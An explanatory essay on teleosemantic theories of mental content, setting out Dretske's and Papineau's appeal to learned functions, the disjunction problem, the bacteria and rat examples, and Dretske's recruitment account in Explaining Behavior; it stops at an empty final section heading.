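# Functions acquired by learning: Dretske's and Papineau's accounts of mental content

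## Content, error and function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what mental states are about by appeal to functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. The approach took shape in the mid-1980s, and *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* credits its beginnings to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Fred Dretske had worked with a notion of information until 1986, when he added functions to his theory. Most writers in this tradition trace functions to natural selection among an organism's ancestors. Dretske and Papineau argue that an individual's own learning can also give its states functions, and that some thoughts and desires get their meaning this way.

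The content of a mental state is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct. Someone who believes that Elvis Presley once visited Paris has a true belief if Elvis did go there and a false one if he did not. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, pictures this as a line dividing the possibilities that would make the belief true from those that would make it false. Desires also have content, but a fulfilled desire is usually called "satisfied" rather than "true". The puzzle is how an arrangement of neurons can represent anything, often things that are far away or long past.

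Sentences and maps also have content, but they derive it from thoughts. An English sentence about Elvis means what it does because English speakers associate it with a certain thought. If that thought had its meaning only because some further thought interpreted it, the explanation would never end. Intentionality, a term revived by Franz Brentano, is the property of being about something. Philosophers call it derived when it comes from the intentionality of something else, and original when it does not. A theory of mental content is primarily a theory of original intentionality, so it cannot explain the content of thoughts by what anybody intended, designed or understood, because intending, designing and understanding already have content. Many philosophers think that consciousness gives thoughts their original intentionality. Papineau disagrees, holding that a state with the same conscious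 character could have represented something else, or nothing.

### The cat and the crumpled paper

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glances down a street and mistakes a piece of crumpled paper in the wind for a slinking cat. The viewer is trying to classify the paper, but the state in the viewer's brain, conventionally named CAT, in capitals, has the content *cat*. This content does not fit the paper, so the viewer misrepresents it. In general, a state misrepresents when it occurs with a content that does not fit the facts.

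A theory of content must allow for error. If CAT stands only for cats, then applying it to paper or to a dog must be a mistake. If such applications could not be mistakes, CAT would not stand for cats in particular.

The simplest account of how CAT got its content is what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes states of its type. Cats cause CAT, so CAT represents cats. But on this occasion crumpled paper caused CAT, so the theory implies that CAT also represents crumpled paper. Its content is then *cat or crumpled paper*, and the viewer, who was looking at crumpled paper, was right. The same reasoning rules out every other error, because anything that causes the state is among the things it represents.

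Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the theory yields contents with an "or" in them where there should be none. Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" gave the problem its best-known form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. A blow to the head may make someone think of a dog, and a causal theorist then has to explain why the thought is about dogs rather than about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head. Some of the unwanted causes involve no mistake. A friend's talk about his childhood dog may make a man think of a cat he once had, and nobody would say the thought is partly about conversations.

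The obvious repairs fail, whether they count only reliable causes or only causes that operate under ideal conditions. Against the first, Robert Cummins argues in the chapter *Covariance II* that any cause is reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, and that many errors are reliable anyway. For example, a person who cannot tell shrews from mice will consistently mistake shrews for mice. The second requires a way to specify ideal conditions without defining them as those in which the mind gets it right.

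Fodor answered that shrews cause MOUSE only because mice do, while mice would still cause MOUSE even if shrews stopped. Cummins doubts this asymmetry. Shrews cause MOUSE by looking like mice, so if that look stopped having its effect, mice would stop causing MOUSE too. Fodor could keep the asymmetry by adopting separate rules for evaluating its two claims. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against this, but he objects that the resulting account would no longer explain anything.

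### Indication

Dretske began from a stricter relation than causation. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal guarantees it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, puts the definition in terms of conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* just when

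P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of there being fuel is one.

Dretske defends the threshold of one, which seems too strict, by considering what would follow if it were 0.9. A signal could then carry the information that a thing is *F*, at 0.91, and the information that it is *G*, at 0.91, without carrying the information that it is both, since two independent probabilities of 0.91 multiply to about 0.83. Similarly, each signal in a chain could carry information about the one before it while the last carried no information about the source, because the probability can fall at each step. Information would also no longer be enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws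 a ball without looking does not know that it is red, although the probability of 0.94 would meet the threshold.

The *k* in the definition is a problem for a theory of original intentionality, because knowing is itself a state with content. Dretske's later theory of content therefore replaces *k* with fixed background conditions, which he calls channel conditions. According to the revised text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state of type R indicates that C is the case if C is the case and, as long as the channel conditions hold, the probability of C given R is one.

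The guarantee need not be a law of nature, but it cannot be a coincidence. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses Dretske's example of a doorbell. In Dretske's neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, because the bell would not ring otherwise. In a neighbourhood where animals regularly press the buttons, the same ring does not indicate that someone is there.

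Much of what animals rely on is local in this way, which leads Stich to doubt that an inner state always indicates something definite. A bird that has eaten a foul-tasting monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs. It will also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but don't store the same noxious substance. The bird's inner state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only *monarch or viceroy* where viceroys are plentiful. If viceroys become gradually rarer from one end of a region to the other, Stich finds no principled point at which the inner state stops indicating *monarch or viceroy* and starts indicating *monarch*. There may therefore be no settled answer to what the inner state of a bird in the middle indicates.

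Indication can never be false. Suppose the needle of a fuel gauge sticks at half full while the tank runs dry. There is no fuel, so the reading does not guarantee fuel and therefore does not indicate it, even falsely. Dretske remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Representation can be false, so it must be more than indication. Indication is also too broad. Whatever carries the information that a thing is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle, and a sound that indicates a ringing bell may also indicate a pressed button.

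Dretske's remedy was to say that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform.

### What a heart is for

Whether that remedy works depends on what a function is. In 1975, Cummins defined functions without appeal to history. Biologists explain what a complex system does by breaking it down into the contributions of its parts, and on his account a part's function is its contribution. The heart pumps, the lungs oxygenate and the vessels transport, and together they keep blood and oxygen moving. These are called causal-role functions, and one finds them by looking at what the parts can do now.

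A heart too diseased to pump makes no such contribution. If its causal-role function is some part of what it can actually do, then pumping is not its function, and it no more malfunctions by not pumping than a kidney does. As with the crumpled paper, performance cannot fall short of the standard because actual performance sets the standard.

Some of Cummins's allies accept the consequence and say that biology does not need the concept of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it performs in a statistically unusual way. Papineau gives an example that counts against this second reply, at least in its simple form. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but that is still their function.

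The rival view looks backwards. A selected-effect function is the effect for which selection favoured an item, or earlier items of its type. Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. On his analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z results from X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

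Pumping blood and making thumping sounds are both effects of having a heart. But thumping does not explain why animals have hearts, so it is not a function of the heart.

Wright's formula has two faults. It requires that Z actually result from X's being there, which again seems to rule out the diseased heart. The condition that X is there because it does Z is also too broad. Suppose a man grips a pole, the grip lets a current run through him, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because of the current, but nobody would say that the grip is for conducting electricity. Wright conceded the case and later required that the effect be some kind of benefit.

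Others dropped the demand for a present result and required that the process be selection. The standard example is Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which she meant for physiology. On her definition, the function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever earlier items of X's type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including a share of their relatives' success) and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind X.

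On this account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and so is malfunctioning. It has that function because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive and so spread the genes for building hearts. Disease in the present heart cannot change that history. Pumping also helped earlier hearts to circulate oxygen and keep animals alive. Papineau, following Neander, counts the most immediate effect, pumping, as the heart's own function, since a fault in the lungs may stop oxygen from circulating while the heart does everything it should.

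A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but no one thinks they are for flying now. Some theorists therefore hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. Defenders of selected-effects accounts often call such functions "normative", but most of them mean only that a trait can malfunction. Whether a history can set a real standard of correctness is a further dispute.

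An evolutionary function, which comes from natural selection among ancestors, can give content to a state. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Papineau determines the content of each call from the behaviour that follows it. The call that makes monkeys look up means *eagle* because looking up protects them from eagles. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up protected monkeys only when there was a real eagle, so only those occasions explain why monkeys have the call. The other calls are false. A crude causal theory would imply instead that the call means *eagle, cloud or aeroplane* and is nearly always true.

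### Toothpicks and telephones

Eagles hunted the ancestors of vervets for long enough for selection to act, but nobody's genes spread because they produced a concept of a toothpick or a desire for a new phone. Neander's definition requires ancestors who had items of the same type, and a genotype that selection favoured because of what those items did. The desire for a new phone meets neither condition. Read strictly, the definition gives such states no function of their own, and a teleosemanticist who relied on it alone would have to deny them content. But they plainly have content, since people want new phones and can mistake a matchstick for a toothpick. Evolutionary functions may be enough for sensory states, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes, the functions of most concepts have to come from somewhere else.

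These functions cannot come from anyone's intentions, because original intentionality would then be borrowed from those intentions. Millikan's solution is that an evolved mechanism can pass functions on to the novel items it produces. She calls these derived functions. Dretske and Papineau appeal to learned functions, which an item acquires through learning in the individual that has it.

The simplest cases of learning are the two kinds of conditioning that psychologists study in animals. In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to produce a response because it predicts another stimulus. Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome shortly before they got food, and after enough repetitions they salivated at the metronome alone. In operant conditioning, a behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. Stich describes a rat in a box where pressing a bar yields food when a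 light is on. After training, the rat presses the bar as soon as it sees the light, if it is hungry. The food is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent.

The rat fits Wright's pattern closely. Pressing the bar produces food, and the rat presses now because pressing has produced food before. This does not require that any ancestor of the rat ever pressed a bar. The pattern also allows for malfunction. If someone unplugs the dispenser, the next press fails to produce food, the effect that explains why the rat is pressing. Pavlov's dogs fit less well. Their food arrived whether or not they salivated, so the consequences of salivating did not establish the new response, and it takes more argument to show that anything like selection was at work.

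For states like these, Dretske and Papineau replace evolutionary history with learning history. A learned function still depends on what happened before, as an evolutionary function does, and neither philosopher returns to basing functions on what a state can do now. Two creatures can therefore be physically identical from the skin inwards and still differ in what their states represent, a consequence most teleosemanticists accept in its evolutionary form. If a second rat happened to be a cell-for-cell match of the trained one but had never been near a light or a bar, it would press the bar just as promptly when the light came on, but its pressing would have no learned function.

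## Dretske's first proposal: conditioning fixes what a state is about

Dretske used learning to explain error several years before he used functions. Since information can never be false, he had to explain in his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, how a false belief could have content. He did this by distinguishing the period when someone is learning a concept from the period afterwards. During learning, a state in the brain comes to carry a certain kind of information, which becomes the state's content. Later, the state can occur without carrying that information, but it keeps its content and so misrepresents.

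### The learning period

Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water. It still means water where a mapmaker has mistakenly put it on dry land. Nobody assigns functions like this to neural states, but in his précis of the book, Dretske proposes that they acquire them while a person learns a concept. To teach a child what a bird is, an adult points out birds and things that are not birds, and gives the child feedback. Eventually something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird, though Dretske admits he cannot explain how this happens. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so the child falsely believes that the airplane is a bird.

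Every signal carries many pieces of information, so Dretske also has to explain why the child ends up with one concept and not several. Whatever carries the information that a glass holds water also carries the information that it holds oxygen atoms. Yet a child who has learned what water is has not learned what oxygen is. Dretske answers that the content depends on which properties of the signal make the child respond. Rust and air contain oxygen, but a child who has learned "water" does not apply the word to them, so the properties that carry information about oxygen are not the ones that make the child respond.

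Dretske thinks forming a concept always discards information in this way. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. The visual experience contains the number, but the person has not extracted it. Similarly, the belief that something is an apple leaves out the apple's colour and the orange lying next to it.

The proposal works only if learning takes place in good conditions. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, quotes a passage from the book in which Dretske says that teachers take special care to make the signals strong enough to deliver the right information. For example, a teacher would show the child a robin on the lawn rather than a speck on the horizon. Once the child has the concept, poorer signals can trigger the same state.

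Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless". He objects that nothing principled ends the learning period, since there is no moment at which a child stops practising with a word and starts using it in earnest. This vagueness matters because the theory relies on the end of learning to separate truth from falsity. If the child calls an airplane a bird during the learning period, airplanes help to determine what the state represents, but if the child does so a day after it ends, the child is wrong. Dretske himself remarks that a child's concept may be refined over time, which makes it even harder to say when learning is over.

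Fodor argues that the theory would fail even if learning did end sharply. Suppose the child saw only birds during the lessons and never made a mistake, but the day after the lessons ended, an airplane triggered the state BIRD. Nothing in the child changed overnight, so an airplane would also have triggered BIRD during the lessons if one had flown over. The information a state carries depends on what would trigger it as well as on what does. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck at half full carries no information about fuel, even when the tank is half full. During the lessons, then, BIRD came to carry the information that something was a bird or an airplane. The child therefore applies BIRD correctly to the airplane, and the theory still faces the disjunction problem.

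Dretske cannot easily reply that only the actual lessons count. Philosophers use the name XYZ for an imaginary liquid that passes for water but has a different chemical composition. Fodor points out that, on Dretske's view, someone who learned "water" from samples of XYZ alone, on a planet that also had H2O, would have a concept covering both. Dretske's treatment of oxygen has a similar consequence. If offering a child some rust can show that the child's concept is not a concept of oxygen, then showing a child an airplane can show that the concept in the bird example is not a concept of birds alone.

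Fodor considers a reply on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the child if an airplane had triggered BIRD during a lesson, but not if a bird had. Fodor thinks neither he nor Dretske could accept this reply. It would make content depend on which responses the teacher intended to reward, whereas Dretske's central idea was that content depends on how the state correlates with the world. It would also bring in intentions, which a theory of original intentionality cannot use.

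In 1984, Fodor himself held that error requires something like a function. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, everyone agrees that the reading is wrong, because they know that a voltmeter is for measuring voltage. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. But the coin is not for measuring either, so there is no reason to say that it represents the air temperature and that body heat makes it inaccurate, rather than the other way round.

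### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske added functions in a 1986 paper called "Misrepresentation". Feser (2010) describes the paper's distinction between natural meaning and functional meaning. Natural meaning is in effect indication, so the ringing of a faulty doorbell does not naturally mean that someone has pushed the button. It does have that functional meaning, because a doorbell is for letting people know that someone has pushed the button. But people gave the doorbell this function, and Dretske needed a case where the function came from nature.

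Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. Each bacterium contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align it with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, and Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that swimming along them leads the bacteria down to the mud. The mud contains relatively little oxygen, which would explain why natural selection favoured the magnets. But someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths. This looks like an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

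Whether this is a misrepresentation depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free sediment, the bar magnet causes a misrepresentation. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, there is no misrepresentation, because the local field does point towards the bar magnet. The bacteria die because, on this occasion, the field does not lead to oxygen-free sediment.

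Natural selection does not settle whether the magnets' function is to indicate the sediment or the local magnetic field. The magnets can lead bacteria to the sediment only by responding to the field, so if selection favoured them for indicating the sediment, it also favoured them for indicating the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske therefore concluded that the bacteria do not provide a clear case of misrepresentation.

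Few people would mind if bacteria represent nothing, but the same argument applies to human perception. When someone looks at a chair across the room, light from the chair produces a pattern of activity in the retina. The person's visual state carries information about the chair by carrying information about the light and the retina. Yet it represents a solid object some distance away, which the person may walk over and sit on. Philosophers call content distal when it is about an object or condition in the world rather than the stimulation that carries information about it. They call the light and the retinal activity proximal because these are nearer to the brain in the chain of causes. The problem of distal content is to explain why the state represents the chair and not the proximal stimuli.

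One possible solution is to give the creature a second way of detecting the same thing. Suppose that the bacteria had light sensors as well as magnets, and that either could put them in the state that makes them swim in a certain direction. Dim light and the magnetic field have little in common except that both lead to the sediment, so it may seem that the state must represent the sediment.

Dretske saw that this does not follow. The state could instead have the function of indicating that either the local field points this way or the light is dimmer this way. A bar magnet would then still not produce an error, because it would make the first half of the disjunction true. Nor would shading part of the water, which would make the second half true. Adding more sensors would not help, because the state could then have the function of indicating a longer disjunction.

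Real magnetic bacteria respond to oxygen as well as magnetism. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* reports that, in the laboratory, they react to high levels of oxygen by swimming towards geomagnetic north in the northern hemisphere and geomagnetic south in the southern. Either direction takes them downwards. They are more complex than the bacteria in Dretske's example, but the philosophical problem remains, because a fixed combination of oxygen level and local field direction still describes only the bacterium's immediate surroundings, not the mud.

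### Ever new signs of the same thing

Dretske's solution was to consider creatures whose list of signs is not fixed. An animal that learns by conditioning can come to respond to stimuli that meant nothing to it before, so long as they predict something that matters to it. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.
2. If a creature can detect something only through a fixed list of proximal stimuli, its state could just as well have the function of indicating that one of those stimuli is present.
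3. A creature that learns by conditioning can acquire any number of new ways to detect the same distal thing.
4. Therefore there is no fixed list of proximal stimuli that its state has the function of indicating over time.
5. The distal thing remains the same as the list grows.
6. Therefore the state has the function of indicating the distal thing.

An imaginary rat lives on stored grain, which sometimes grows a mould that produces a toxin. The rat has an inner state, R, that makes it refuse food. After musty grain has made the rat sick several times, a musty smell is enough to trigger R. So far, R could be about the toxin or about the smell, the same ambiguity that arose with the bacteria.

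The rat then moves to a barn where the mouldy grain has no smell but is slightly blue. It falls ill again, and blue grain starts to trigger R. Later it learns that toxic grain feels gritty. If R is about proximal stimuli, its content has changed twice, from *musty* to *musty or blue* and then to *musty, blue or gritty*, and it will change again if the rat learns a fourth sign. If R is about the toxin, its content has been the same all along.

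Now suppose the farmer dyes some clean grain blue, and the rat refuses it. If R has the content *musty, blue or gritty*, then R is correct, because the grain is blue. But if R has the content *toxic*, the rat has made the kind of mistake that Dretske could not find in the bacteria.

Step 4 rules out only a single list that stays the same over time, so a critic might accept that R's content changes. R could have one function this month and a slightly different one the next. To exclude this, Dretske needs a reason to prefer one lasting function to a series of short-lived ones, and a fairly good one is available. Blueness is connected to mustiness only because both went with the toxin. The toxin can therefore explain why the rat added blueness to the earlier list, but the list itself cannot. On a selected-effect view, what explains why a thing is there determines its function.

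But the example also raises a difficulty. The rat did not have to learn to get sick from the toxin, and it learned about smells and colours only because sickness followed them. If an additive without lasting effects had made the rat equally sick, the rat would have learned the signs of the additive in the same way. So perhaps R has the function of indicating food that causes sickness, whatever the food contains. R would still misrepresent the dyed grain, which does not cause sickness. Conditioning seems to make R about more than the smell and colour of the grain, but it is less clear that it makes R about the toxin.

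### When the list closes

In 1987 Barry Loewer pointed out that conditioning ends at death. If the rat dies after learning its third sign, there is a complete list of the stimuli that R came to indicate during its life: musty, blue and gritty. Step 4 was supposed to rule out such closed lists, but every mortal creature leaves one behind. The problem does not depend on death, because a living rat has also learned only a finite number of signs at any given moment.

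The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Loewer also thought of a reply but was unsure it would succeed. Dretske could count the signs the creature might have learned as well as those it did learn. If the rat had lived longer, it might have discovered that toxic grain floats or comes in a certain kind of sack. There is no obvious end to the signs it might have learned.

But it is hard to say which of these possible signs should count. The rat could have learned the signs of many other things, including the additive. If only possible signs of the toxin count, the reply assumes that R is about the toxin, which is what the argument was meant to establish. If every stimulus that conditioning could have connected to R counts, the stimuli may have nothing in common except that sickness would have followed them.

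The reply also fits badly with the idea that functions depend on history. What earlier hearts might have done makes no difference to what hearts are for. Similarly, a sign the rat never learned played no part in making R what it is. If functions are to depend on what could have happened, we need a different account of them from the one in the previous section.

Once possibilities count, Fodor's airplane example may seem to raise a problem again, since blue dye would have triggered R during the learning period just as an airplane would have triggered BIRD. Dretske has a better answer here than he had in 1981. If the farmer had mixed dyed clean grain with the mouldy grain while the rat was still learning about blueness, the rat would have eaten some of it without falling ill, and blueness would have predicted sickness less well. The rat's sickness, or the lack of it, would have served the same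 purpose as a teacher's corrections without involving anyone's intentions. Fodor's other complaint still applies, though, because content would depend on the consequences of responding to a state as well as on what the state correlates with.

We can also answer Loewer by asking why the rat learned the three signs it did, without considering future signs. It learned each one because that sign accompanied the toxin. This remains true after the rat dies, and even if the list of signs is closed. I think this is a better answer than the appeal to possible signs, but it has a drawback.

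This way of fixing distal content does not depend on learning. If bacteria had evolved both magnets and light sensors, the sediment would explain why they had each one, just as the toxin explains why the rat learned each of its signs. A creature that had evolved several ways of detecting something would then have distal content too, and Dretske's reason for restricting such content to creatures that learn would fail.

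Keeping the list open also causes a problem because indication allows no exceptions. A process can select R for indicating the toxin only if R does indicate it, so the rat cannot have any false alarms while it is learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor later doubted that learning would be free of false alarms often enough. The 1986 proposal makes this requirement harder to meet, because the rat may always be learning some further sign. Dretske could say that the channel conditions exclude dyed grain and other misleading circumstances, but he would then have to specify those conditions without just listing whatever misleads the rat.

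### Perception without learning

Many perceptual abilities do not seem to be learned. Fodor had already complained that Dretske's 1981 theory left no way for innate information to be false. Dretske did allow for innate concepts in his 1981 book, but under his 1986 proposal, only a system that can learn can have states with determinate content.

Part of the visual system, for example, responds to the orientation of lines. Suppose that this part is innate and cannot acquire new ways of detecting orientation. Then, as with the bacteria's magnets, it would be indeterminate what its states are about. When slanting lines around a vertical line make it look tilted, the visual system would not be determinately in error, even though this is a textbook illusion. The problem may extend beyond perception, since some psychologists, including Susan Carey, think that certain core concepts are also innate.

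Even an innate state could meet Dretske's condition, which requires that a creature be able to learn new signs. An infant might be born with a state that responds to faces and later connect the same state with voices. But before the infant makes any new connection, the state's content would have to come from learning that has not yet happened. Dretske would then have to appeal again to signs that a creature could have learned, with the difficulties they raise. If part of the visual system can never acquire new signs, this defence does not apply to it.

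In 2018 Schulte tried to explain distal content without conditioning. He proposed that a perceptual state has distal content only if a constancy mechanism produces it, and he added two further conditions. A constancy mechanism keeps perception steady while stimulation changes. As a friend walks away, for instance, the image on the retina shrinks but the friend does not seem to. Such a mechanism could be innate, so this approach might cover perception that Dretske's leaves out. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that a core part of Schulte's solution is only a restrictive version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for the restriction. It also criticises his "naturalness" condition, which is meant to exclude disjunctive contents, as ad hoc. Some such condition is hard to avoid, however, because an innate constancy mechanism may well respond to a fixed range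 of stimuli, even if that range is wide.

By 1988 Dretske no longer required conditioning for all content, only for content that explains behaviour. This change again left him without an account of how innate perception comes to be about distal things.

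## Dretske's later account: learning recruits indicators to control behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned to the problem of how the content of a thought can affect what someone does. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce the problem with a man called Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But Fred's legs also moved because nerves sent electrical impulses to his muscles. A biologist might one day trace these back through his brain without mentioning drinks, and Fred's belief would then seem to have nothing left to explain.

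Even if the belief is one of the brain states the biologist will find, its content might play no part in moving Fred's legs. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates the problem with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the physical properties of the sound, and would break even if she were singing nonsense. Fred's brain state might likewise move his legs through its electrical properties alone. This worry is worse for anyone who thinks, as Dretske does, that content depends on history, because muscles respond only to what reaches them now.

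### Why C causes M

Dretske begins by distinguishing behaviour from bodily movement. A rat moves its paw when something inside the rat makes the paw move, but not when an experimenter lifts it. Dretske therefore identifies a piece of behaviour with the whole process in which an inner state C causes a bodily movement M, rather than with M, which is only the end of that process. Asking why the rat moved its paw means asking why C caused M, which is a different question from why the paw went up.

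The question is also ambiguous. Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warming day when the garage door suddenly opens. The warmth bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This is the triggering cause, which explains why the door opened just then. But a visitor would still want to know why the thermostat runs the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps someone wired it up as a joke. Either answer gives the structuring cause, which explains why one event is set up to produce another. In Dretske's (2004) computer example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program are the structuring causes.

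Dretske proposes that content is one of the structuring causes of behaviour. Even if biologists can fully explain what triggered Fred's walk to the kitchen, the content of his belief can still help to explain why he is set up so that this brain state sends him there.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that this only postpones the conflict, since a neuroscientist could also describe how the connection between C and M formed. Dretske can reply that if learning formed the connection, a description of only what happened inside the animal's head would leave out why learning connected C, and not some other state, to M. Explaining that requires looking at what was happening around the animal when C occurred.

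### The rat and the light

A rat in a box illustrates how this is supposed to work. Pressing a bar gets the rat food only when a light is on. F stands for the light's being on.

1. Before training, the light puts the rat into an inner state C, which indicates F. C does not yet make the rat press anything.
2. The rat moves about and sometimes happens to press the bar. If the light is off, nothing happens. If it is on, food arrives.
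3. Food therefore follows presses that the rat makes while it is in C, and this gradually gives C control over pressing.
4. In the end C causes M whenever the rat is hungry, where M is the movement that presses the bar.

As Lockery and Stich point out, C would not have gained this control if food had not depended on the light. So the fact that C indicates the light is part of the explanation of why C causes M. Dretske calls the process recruitment: learning puts an indicator in control of a movement because of what it indicates. Once this has happened, he says, C "acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F". Since a state represents what it has the function of indicating, C now has the content *the light is on*. (Whether real conditioning connects inner states to movements in this way is a matter for experiment.)

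Suppose some weeks later the light is off, but stray activity in the rat's visual system produces C anyway. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. C does not indicate the light here, but it still has the function it acquired in training. It therefore still has the content *the light is on*, and it misrepresents. If this had happened before the training, it would not have been a mistake, because C had no function then.

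Dretske counts C as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". He borrows from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer", and the rat now steers by C. Ludwig explains that Dretske identifies a pure desire for food with the rat's tendency to form a connection between an indicator and a movement when the movement brings food. This tendency also makes food a reinforcer for the rat.

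Stich doubts that the account can show that C is about the light. In his version of the experiment, closing a switch turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that the laboratory has electricity and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich thinks electricity is an implausible candidate for what C has the function of indicating, but he cannot see how to choose among some of the others, and Dretske does not define "function" in a way that would settle it. Stich thinks the problem also arises outside the laboratory. He imagines a dog, Fido, that has learned to hide when it hears its master fumble with the door lock, because the master both fumbles with the lock and beats the dog when he is drunk. Fido's inner state could be about the noise, the drunkenness or the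 coming beating.

The choice of content determines which responses are errors. With the dispenser disconnected and the light still working, C is correct when the light comes on if its content is *the light is on*, but false if its content is *pressing will bring food*. The rat's training gives some support to the second content, because food came as a result of the bar's connection to the dispenser, and the rat would have learned nothing from a light that came on at other times. Dretske's 1986 argument also supports it. If the rat later learned that a buzzer also meant food, and the buzzer came to produce C, the connected bar would be what the light and the buzzer had in common. Dretske would then have to give up the natural description of C as a belief about the light.

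### Why instinct is different

Dretske now required conditioning only for content that explains behaviour, so he could allow that an instinctive state has content, though that content does not explain the animal's behaviour.

Dretske discusses a moth that takes evasive action when it hears a bat. Something in the moth, C, indicates a bat and causes M, a change of flight. Moths that responded like this survived more often, so C may well have the evolutionary function of indicating bats. But this moth's C causes M because the moth's genes built it that way. If the moth had hatched on an island without bats, its C would still have caused M, even with no bats to indicate. The rat's C, by contrast, controls its bar pressing because of what C indicated in the rat's own life.

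The obvious objection is that C indicated bats in the moth's ancestors, and that this is why there are moths with such a C. Dretske replies that natural selection explains what a population is like, but not why an individual is the way it is. If a choir admits only people who can read music, its auditions explain why all its members can read music, but not why any particular singer can. Her lessons explain that. Similarly, selection got rid of moths that failed to turn away but did not rewire any of them, whereas learning did rewire the rat.

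This reply depends on a disputable claim about natural selection. Auditions do not affect which singers are born, but selection affects which moths breed, and so which genes later moths can inherit. If the moth's wiring took several successive mutations to build, it probably would not have occurred in this moth or any other unless selection had preserved the early ones. Dretske could accept this and still say that nothing *this* moth's C has indicated explains why it causes M. The argument then depends on whether an animal's own reasons have to come from its own past, and it will not persuade anyone willing to explain the moth's behaviour by what its ancestors' states indicated.

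As Rupert describes the account, a state can also come to represent something because reinforcement *maintains* its control over an innate movement, so the distinction is not simply between innate and acquired connections. Suppose a chick pecks at small specks by instinct but would stop if they never turned out to be food. Its first peck is purely instinctive, but after a week of eating grain, it may be pecking partly because of what its inner state has indicated.

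*Explaining Behavior* also classifies representational systems by the source of their functions, and *The Nature of Consciousness* lists the three types. The symbols in a Type I system, such as a map or a code, have no power of their own to represent anything. A Type II system, such as a gauge, uses real indicators, but people decide what it is for. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature by bending, and an engineer wired it to the furnace for that reason. A Type III system is natural, and has its functions without anyone assigning them. The thermostat and the rat have a similar structure, but a person with beliefs and goals recruited the thermostat's indicator, so the thermostat's intentionality is derived.

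Both the moth and the rat are Type III systems. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske named the two kinds of function they illustrate. He says that a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property for some range of objects. It does this by going into different states for different values of the property. For example, part of the visual system might go into one state when a line is vertical and another when it leans ten degrees. These states have *systemic* functions, which they get from the function of the whole system, and in the senses that function comes from evolution. A state has an *acquired* function if learning has given that particular state something further to indicate.

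Dretske uses this distinction to separate sensory experiences, which represent what they do because of their systemic functions, from beliefs and other thoughts, which depend on acquired functions. A baby and its mother may both see the slant of a picture on the wall, but only the mother believes that the picture is crooked, because only she has learned to classify things as crooked. Because the visual system has an evolved function, it can also misrepresent a vertical line as tilted, though the problem of distal content remains.

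### Mistakes during training

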